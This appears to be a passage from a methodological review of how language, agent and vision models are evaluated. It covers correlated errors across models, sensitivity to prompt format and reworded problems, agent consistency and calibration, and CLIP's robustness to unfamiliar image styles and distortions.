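*Do You Trust Me?* tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and drew a conclusion about "contemporary LLM architectures". The trust-related signals were clearest in the middle-to-late layers of all three. This is decent evidence about small models of this design, but it doesn't show whether a model dozens of times larger processes the same information in the same place.

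Researchers also test weaker models when a stronger one is available. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers whose main model had a stronger sibling that was released within 90 days of it and was already available at the time of testing. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points, but this figure depends heavily on one pair. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and the recorded release dates of those two models were exactly 90 days apart. Correcting GPT-4's date by one day excluded that pair and lowered the median to 8.54 points.

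Testing a small model is often sensible, since it may be the only kind a university can run, and many companies use small models themselves. The problem is drawing conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts do this, and the practice has become more common each year.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

One defence of testing only a few models is that most developers train on much the same web text. If their models therefore fail on the same questions, two or three should be enough.

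Kim and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that different models often make the same mistakes. They compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against one third by chance. Across 349 open models on another set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, accuracy predicted agreement better than a shared developer did, but among the 349, a shared developer or design mattered more.

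*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that a flawed question can lead different models to the same "wrong" answer. Models with different names are also not always independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how much information a group of similar models provides. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

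$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}\approx 2.2.$$

All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The models may well share mistakes, but these correlations alone can't show it. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so all forecasters' errors on a question contain the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing could choose unrelated probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors will still have a correlation of $0.25/(0.25+0.04)\approx 0.86$.

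Other studies find large differences. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models tested failed the same 5.2% of problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions, no question was missed by all of them. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that generative models tended to misclassify the same documents, while RoBERTa, an older kind of model that learned more from the task's own training data, made different mistakes.

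Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a correlation can mislead. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of shared error is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models will be wrong on 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it much more, to 4.2%.

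Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, reading each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly. The shared error rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a study of only two or three models could easily have found a rate near either end of that range.

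These studies also mostly measure which questions models get wrong, not how their behaviour changes when a researcher rewords a question or swaps a name. Two models can miss the same questions and still lose very different amounts of accuracy after rewording. A small sample of models may therefore be enough to discover a fault, especially one that comes from the web, but not to estimate reliably how common or severe it is. The correlations between models' errors are a better reason to choose models that differ from one another than to test fewer models.

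### What a defensible sample reports

At a minimum, a study needs to give each model's exact version, the dates of testing and the settings. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as whether the model could use tools and whether it ran in a reasoning mode, in which it can work through a problem at length before answering.

Few papers report the date of their tests or the full settings of the model. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave a test date. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

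Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades could reduce a score of 80.8% on a software-engineering benchmark to about 10%. Some of the downgrades also switch to an older model, and six of the nine effects are estimates rather than direct measurements, so the result only illustrates how two honest studies of "Claude" could reach opposite conclusions.

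The sample also needs several model families, ideally with more than one size from each, so that readers can distinguish the effects of scale from those of a developer's methods. Separate results for each model are more useful than an average, and repeating the analysis with a different model left out each time would reveal a case like Llama-3.2-1B. If only open models are practical to test, the conclusion should name them. Survey writers can't choose which models earlier researchers tested, but they can list the model's version and the test date beside each finding.

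## How robust are language models to changes in wording, setting and domain?

Researchers usually test a language model's robustness by changing a question in a way that shouldn't affect the model's ability to answer it. The table shows the common tests, using an airline's booking assistant as an example.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording | "Give me an aisle seat" becomes "I'd like to sit on the aisle" |
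| Format | Layout, punctuation or labels | Options A, B and C become 1, 2 and 3 |
| Irrelevant addition | A detail that doesn't affect the answer | The passenger mentions that her suitcase is red |
| Changed numbers | The values in a problem | Three bags at $40 become four bags at $35 |
| Repeated run | Nothing | The same request again |
| Specialist domain | The subject | Cargo insurance instead of seats |

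Changing the numbers in a question changes the right answer but not the method. Changing the subject can change the method too, so a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. Swapping a name that signals a person's group tests fairness. Changes that an attacker picks to do the most damage are a separate test.

Robustness, $R$, is again the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. If a rewording makes ten correct answers wrong and corrects ten others, $R$ is still 1, even though those twenty changes matter to a user who asks a question only once.

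### Prompt formats and rigid scoring

Early results on prompt format were alarming. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts for the same prompt. The rules might replace the colon after "Passage" with a dash, change the capitalization, or number the options with Roman numerals. The researchers tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

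Across ten random prompt layouts for each task, the median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Using larger models or adding worked examples did not eliminate these gaps. The layout could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion version of Llama 2 led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time.

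The gap between the best and worst layouts is larger than the effect of a typical change of layout, and it can only grow as researchers try more layouts. A more serious objection is to the scoring, because Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such methods often mark a right answer wrong because the model would have phrased it differently.

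Researchers gave seven models, the newest from April 2025, the same questions in 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules and again with another language model, which saw the correct answer and judged whether the reply meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the language model judged the answers. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

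Automatic rules can work well if they are flexible enough. For a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that recognise equivalent expressions, and the results were as stable as the judge's.

This casts doubt on the size of the effects that Sclar and colleagues found, but it doesn't show how much of them would remain, because Hua and colleagues tested newer models on different tasks. Rigid scoring can also reflect real use. If a company's software searches each reply for the word "yes", it won't recognize "certainly" as a correct answer.

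Hua and colleagues also had people mark 50 answers per template for each of the six question sets, using one model per set. On 73% of questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates, which they take as evidence of stability. On the other 27%, however, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Average accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

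With twelve templates, the answer to each question has many chances to change, so 27% overstates the risk from a single rewording. Hua and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.81. This implies that two templates picked at random would disagree about the same question at most 9% of the time, which is far less worrying than a 76-point swing but still not negligible.

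### Arithmetic problems with new numbers

A model may have seen a popular test during training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, looked for signs of this contamination in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. In another set, they also added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer.

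In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause as well | $R$ for new names and numbers | $R$ for the clause |
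|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% | 0.95 | 0.22 |

The last column compares the problems with the clause to the altered problems without it. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer by adding steps that were needed to reach the answer, and most models' scores fell. This tests difficulty more than robustness, since the longer problems require more work.

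They concluded that the models were probably imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. The drop in scores when the numbers were changed is weak evidence for this. A score of about 85% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a four-point drop could easily be chance. Comparing each problem with its own variants removes some of that noise. Most models did better on the originals, but they all answered the same 100, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would show a drop.

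Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original open models. They checked whether the variants lowered the odds of a right answer, allowing for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, even though Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Adjusting for the larger numbers removed about half of the remaining significant results.

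The prompt mattered here too. Długosz and colleagues tested the eight affected models with four other prompts, one of which did little more than reword the worked examples. For five of the eight models, the new names and numbers no longer had a significant effect under any of these prompts. If these models had simply memorised the original problems, it isn't obvious why a new prompt would help. But a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the statistical assumptions.

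None of this explains the results for irrelevant clauses, which Długosz and colleagues didn't study. GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% is much too large to be chance. Some of it may come from ambiguous questions, though the kiwi problem isn't ambiguous. In one problem, a customer asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a person might also wonder whether to leave those out.

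Worked examples helped surprisingly little. Some models still failed after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, has the best score in the table. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would handle the kiwi problem.

### Running the same task five times

Much more recently, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark, which require steps such as browsing the web or reading a spreadsheet. The final answer must match the key. They also used 26 customer-service cases from τ-bench, in which the agent helps a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. They left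 out the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because those contained errors.

They divide their four dimensions into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same researchers publish their results.

| Dimension | Measure | Lowest to highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run | 0.55–0.87 |
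| | Same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar use of time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Altered data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Telling successes from failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score (overall quality of confidence) | 0.43–0.84 |
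| Safety | Keeping to the rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The first measure is the consistency score $(2p-1)^2$ from earlier, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}=1-4p(1-p)=(2p-1)^2.$$

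A task that an agent solves in four runs out of five has $p=0.8$ and scores $(1.6-1)^2=0.36$. The score is low, even though the agent usually succeeds, because four of the ten possible pairs of runs have one success and one failure. A task solved in three runs out of five scores only 0.04.

With only five runs, the formula gives scores that are slightly too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 because it sometimes gets four or five successes by luck. An earlier version gave scores that were much too low, because a mistake in the variance calculation assigned 0 to every task whose runs did not all have the same result. Rabanser and colleagues corrected the mistake after four readers reported it.

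The scores are easier to interpret as rates of disagreement between runs. Two runs of the same task ended differently about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and about 8% of the time for the most consistent. The researchers had switched off random sampling wherever the model allowed it, but tiny rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers can still change an output. The agents might have been less consistent with sampling on, as it often is in practice.

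Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more.

### Broken tools and reworded instructions

The agents seemed to cope well with broken tools. At least half lost no accuracy when the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and error messages, and the median $R$ for altered data formats was 0.96. For reworded instructions, the median was 0.87, which would lower an accuracy of 75% to about 65%. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that an agent can handle a failed connection but not a casually worded request.

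Part of the explanation may be that the fault test was mild. The researchers' program gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but their pseudocode then has the program retry the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The chance that a call fails for good is therefore

$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=0.021.$$

An agent that makes 20 calls has about a one in three chance of encountering at least one lasting failure, whereas the rewordings affected every task. The result shows that agents can tolerate occasional faults, but not that wording is the greater danger in general.

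GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. This style is realistic, but the rewriting can also change the task. In one of the published examples, a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower becomes a question about Paris, which removes a step. A rewrite could also lose a detail that the agent needs.

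When instructions were reworded, most of the best models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline task has few valid solutions, so a slight misunderstanding does less harm than in an open-ended search, where it can misdirect the agent from the start. The objection from Hua and colleagues suggests that the difference could instead come from scoring. GAIA requires the answer to match the key, apart from small differences in formatting, while τ-bench checks only what happened to the booking. If a casual instruction leads to a casually phrased answer, GAIA may count it as wrong. Having people or a language model judge the GAIA answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

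### Does an agent know when it will fail?

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude, but all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench.

Good calibration doesn't always help a user decide which answers to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. Rabanser and colleagues also paired successes with failures and measured how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Random guessing would score 0.5. The highest score was 0.75, and the most accurate agent scored only 0.54. Scores have generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest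 models score lower than older ones.

Errors in a benchmark can make agents look worse calibrated than they are. When an agent solves a task correctly but the answer key is wrong, its justified confidence counts as overconfidence. Dropping the 24 faulty airline tasks noticeably improved measured calibration.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation in the airline tasks was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding too much. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge violations, which they acknowledge is a possible source of error. They left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

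### Is reliability just accuracy by another name?

The overall reliability score in Princeton's table averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Across the table's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

These are different scales, so a smaller rise in reliability doesn't by itself mean slower progress. Between the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability, robustness rose from 0.92 to 0.94, consistency from 0.72 to 0.82, and predictability from 0.43 to 0.84. More than three quarters of the improvement therefore came from predictability. Robustness had little room to improve because it was already high for the weakest agents.

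Even that improvement partly reflects accuracy. The researchers measure predictability with the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Suppose an agent always reports 90% confidence, whatever the task. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks, it scores

$$1-\left(0.8\times0.1^2+0.2\times0.9^2\right)=0.83.$$

If the agent succeeds on only 17% of tasks, the same uninformative confidence scores about 0.33. The most accurate real agent, with an accuracy of 80.0%, scored 0.81. This measure depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92. Adjusting for accuracy would make the progress in reliability look even smaller, which supports their main conclusion.

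They also consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, so reliability needn't be measured separately. A model that is always right is always consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence. They agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but argue that current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tasks.

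Accuracy guarantees high consistency only when an agent rarely fails. Under the consistency formula, the lowest possible consistency for an agent with average accuracy $a$ is $(2a-1)^2$, which occurs when every task has the same chance of success. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 95% it can't be below 0.81, and at 99% it can't be below 0.96.

Agents with similar accuracy can differ in reliability. One with 50.3% accuracy had an overall reliability of 0.80, while another with 52.8% had 0.73. The agent with the highest overall reliability ranked fourth in accuracy, at 74.6%, more than four percentage points behind each of the top three.

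A second objection is that some of these qualities aren't always desirable. Someone brainstorming company names, for example, doesn't want the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users ignore or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. Their study is also limited to one agent design per benchmark, and they acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective.

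### Specialist subjects

A model that is stable on everyday questions may be less stable in a specialist field. In the answers that people marked for Hua and colleagues, Gemma 2 got the same verdict under all 12 templates on 86% of the school science questions, but on only 52% of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap could come from a weakness in specialist subjects or from guessing, since a small change in wording may be enough to change a guess on a multiple-choice question. Counting only the questions that the model usually gets right would give a fairer comparison.

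Harder tasks don't always make an agent more fragile. On GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, accuracy fell as the tasks became harder, but robustness to faults and altered data formats stayed about the same. Specialised settings aren't always more difficult than general ones either. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools and must follow an airline's rules, but hardly at all on GAIA's general questions, perhaps because strict rules make it easier to behave consistently.

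Results from one field are weak evidence about another. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under them. A change to the model, the prompt or a tool can invalidate that evidence. By this standard, a high score on a medical licensing exam would support a claim about exam questions, but a hospital would still need to test the model on its own patients' notes.

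The definition of failure also matters more in such fields. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts a right answer based on unsound reasoning as a failure. It counts it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. Most exams, by contrast, give full marks for a right answer reached by guessing and none for referring the question to someone else.

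## How robust are vision models to images unlike their training data?

Much of this research starts with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. For years, researchers trained image classifiers on its 1.3 million training photographs and tested them on other photographs from it. They later built variants of the test set that show the same kinds of object in different kinds of picture. The accuracies in the table come from *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which tested one version of CLIP.

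| Test set | What the pictures show | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 62.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 55.0% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 65.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 39.7% |
| ImageNet-A | Objects in scenes odd enough to fool most models | 30.3% |

These scores alone don't show how robust CLIP is. ImageNet-R has only 200 categories, so correct guesses are easier, and CLIP's higher score there doesn't mean it recognises paintings better than photographs. Models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on the variants, so a good score on sketches may only reflect a model's general accuracy rather than its robustness.

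### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by comparing each model with others that do equally well on the standard test. They collected results for 204 models and fitted a curve, $\beta$, to the ones that nobody had specially trained for robustness. The curve predicts a model's accuracy on a variant from its accuracy on ImageNet. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the prediction:

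$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{variant}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet usually get 40% on sketches, and those with 85% usually get 52%. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 55% on sketches has an effective robustness of 15 points, because it scores 15 points above the usual 40% on sketches. A model that scores 85% and 52% has no effective robustness, although it is good at both tests.

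A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls on both ImageNet and the variant. If a new training method lowers the second model's scores to 75% on ImageNet and 45% on sketches, its effective robustness rises from 0 to 5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the variant itself, which here is −7 points. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive, and few of the models they tested met this standard.

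Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and tested it "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. They reported that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the variants by up to 75%.

A small part of the improvement came from CLIP's ability to use each test set's own category names. An ordinary ImageNet classifier can only choose among 1,000 fixed categories, and none of them is simply "person". To test such a classifier on video frames of people, researchers had counted the answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". Using each test set's own names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, though most of the gain came from a few test sets.

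### Data or design?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, including learning from captions instead of fixed labels and training on 400 million images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of the captions from that of the images. They built a version of ImageNet with captions, then trained CLIP models on it and ordinary classifiers on the same images. The CLIP models were no more robust than the classifiers, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

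*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that CLIP models trained on large web collections were far more robust than those trained on the captioned ImageNet, which typically lost more than half their accuracy on the variants. The web-trained models kept part of that advantage even after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

The model's design may still matter somewhat. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs trained on the same 12 million captioned images. A standard image encoder averaged 27.2% accuracy across five ImageNet variants. A similar encoder with a different way of representing the positions of image patches got 33.2%, and a design that uses a Mamba network instead of the usual transformer got 35.2%. These are raw accuracies, so some of the difference may come from better recognition in general rather than robustness. The Mamba version also had a different text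 encoder.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), a pilot study, found that CLIP was clearly more robust than standard models to naturally occurring changes, such as those in the ImageNet variants, but generally not to other kinds. If robustness depends mostly on the training data, this may be because CLIP was trained on images from the web, where photographs of odd scenes, paintings and sketches are all common.

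### Copies of the test and pictures in the same style

Because images collected from the web might include their test images, Radford and colleagues searched 35 test sets for near-copies of training images. They found none in nine sets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy on a test set by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest gain they detected was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. On a test of recognizing where photographs were taken, 21.5% of the images had near-copies in the training data, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions often didn't name the place. The search may have missed some copies, and the researchers couldn't check for this across all 400 million training images.

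This rules out one kind of contamination, in which the model has seen the test images themselves. But a model that has never seen a particular sketch of a dog may still have seen millions of other sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls this domain contamination and measures how much of CLIP's performance depends on it.

They worked with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, after removing near-duplicates, which left about 200 million. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as either natural, if the texture was fine and realistic, or renditions, if it was flat or simplified, as in a sketch or cartoon. They then trained classifiers on the labels and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images selected for each type were correct. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions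 made up at least 7.9% of the web collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

The researchers next trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets, because some of the "sketch" and "painting" tests contained photographs.

| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
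| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On the uncleaned tests, the model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on renditions, while the model trained on the random sample scored 40.7%. The ratio between their scores stayed about the same with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images.

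The 57 million images in the second row of the table came from the same filters, and swapping in renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions while barely changing accuracy on natural images. This is good evidence that the lack of renditions mattered, and not just the loss of other helpful images that strict filtering may also have removed, such as unusual photographs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of image. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance when there are hundreds of categories to choose from, so the model had learned something from photographs that also works for drawings. They also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. On the variants made of photographs, the model trained only on natural images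 had about the same effective robustness as the models trained on the mixed web collection, so CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs doesn't depend on having seen drawings.

The reason CLIP is good at classifying drawings doesn't matter to someone who only wants to sort drawings, but it matters for images that the web doesn't contain. Radford and colleagues found an early example when they tested CLIP on MNIST, a set of small, simple images of handwritten digits. CLIP classified only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a very basic statistical model using the raw pixels. Almost nothing in CLIP's training data looked like these images. Radford and colleagues thought that CLIP does little to solve the problem of generalisation, and that its training is instead an attempt to avoid the problem by using so much data that nothing is new.

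### Can other styles stand in for a missing one?

No training set can include every kind of image, so it would help if training on several styles prepared a model for an unfamiliar one. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this with much smaller models. They kept the training set about the same size, varied its mix of styles, and always tested the models on sketches from the same categories.

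| Training images | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All of these, plus sketches of other categories from the same collection | 28.1% |
| All of these, plus sketches of objects outside the test's list of possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

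Training on a variety of styles closed about 43% of the gap between the model trained mostly on photographs and the one trained on sketches of the right objects. But the models failed on very rough, quick doodles even after training on all the other styles.

In the third row, training on sketches of some categories surprisingly made the model slightly worse at sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If a model sees sketches of cats but never of dogs, it can learn that a sketch is probably a cat, and it will then choose "cat" for a sketch of a dog. The fourth row supports this explanation. When the training sketches showed objects that weren't possible answers in the test, the shortcut no longer led to a wrong answer, and accuracy rose by almost nine points. Adding a few examples of a new kind of image can therefore do harm if they cover only some of the categories.

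### Distortions that are rare on the web

The usual test of how models handle damaged images has been ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, fog and compression to ImageNet photographs. Classifiers trained on clean photographs had never seen such damage, but modern models are often trained on images from the web, where blurred and badly compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests whether a modern model can cope with something new, and designed six artificial distortions to replace it.

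They applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave about 131,000 images. They tested 58 vision models on these images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000. Nineteen people also classified distorted images in a darkened room, over 11,400 trials in total. In each trial, the person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a category.

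| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best person | Best of 18 models with detailed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace its tiles | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent line segments redraw it | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitch | Strips and colours shift sideways | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become much lighter or darker | 63.4% | 98.6% |
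| Geometric shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover it | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover it | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best human participants averaged 55.2%, and participants overall averaged 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, and ResNet-50, an older classifier, 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten the best models on similar tests.

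The comparison is a little unfair to people. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best scores of different people. Participants also had only a few seconds for each image, although more time might not have helped much with a photograph hidden under stickers. Many of the models had already trained on ImageNet, the source of the photographs, so the objects and the style of photography were familiar to them even though the distortions were new.

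To support their claim that the distortions are rare in web data, Li and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between image collections. The distance from LAION's images was about 70 for the new test and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that the new test is harder for models, but difficulty alone doesn't show that the images are unfamiliar. Some of the distortions, such as photo mosaics, do exist on the web. The evidence shows that these distortions are less familiar than blur, but models may still have seen similar images.

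Another of their experiments shows how much familiarity with a distortion can improve accuracy. They fine-tuned one CLIP-based model on other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. If the model's web training data had happened to include many such images, it might have looked extremely robust without being any better at handling a new distortion.

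Model size may partly explain why these results are better than those of the CLIP models that never saw drawings. Those models were small, while the best models in the LAION-C test were much larger. The two studies also use different standards. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compare a model with a similar one that had seen the right kind of picture, while Li and colleagues compare models with people. A model can beat people on distorted images and still be much less accurate than it is on undistorted ones. The CLIP-based model just mentioned got 99.8% of the undistorted photographs right before fine-tuning but averaged 57.3% on the distorted ones, so its robustness ratio, $R$, is only 0.57.

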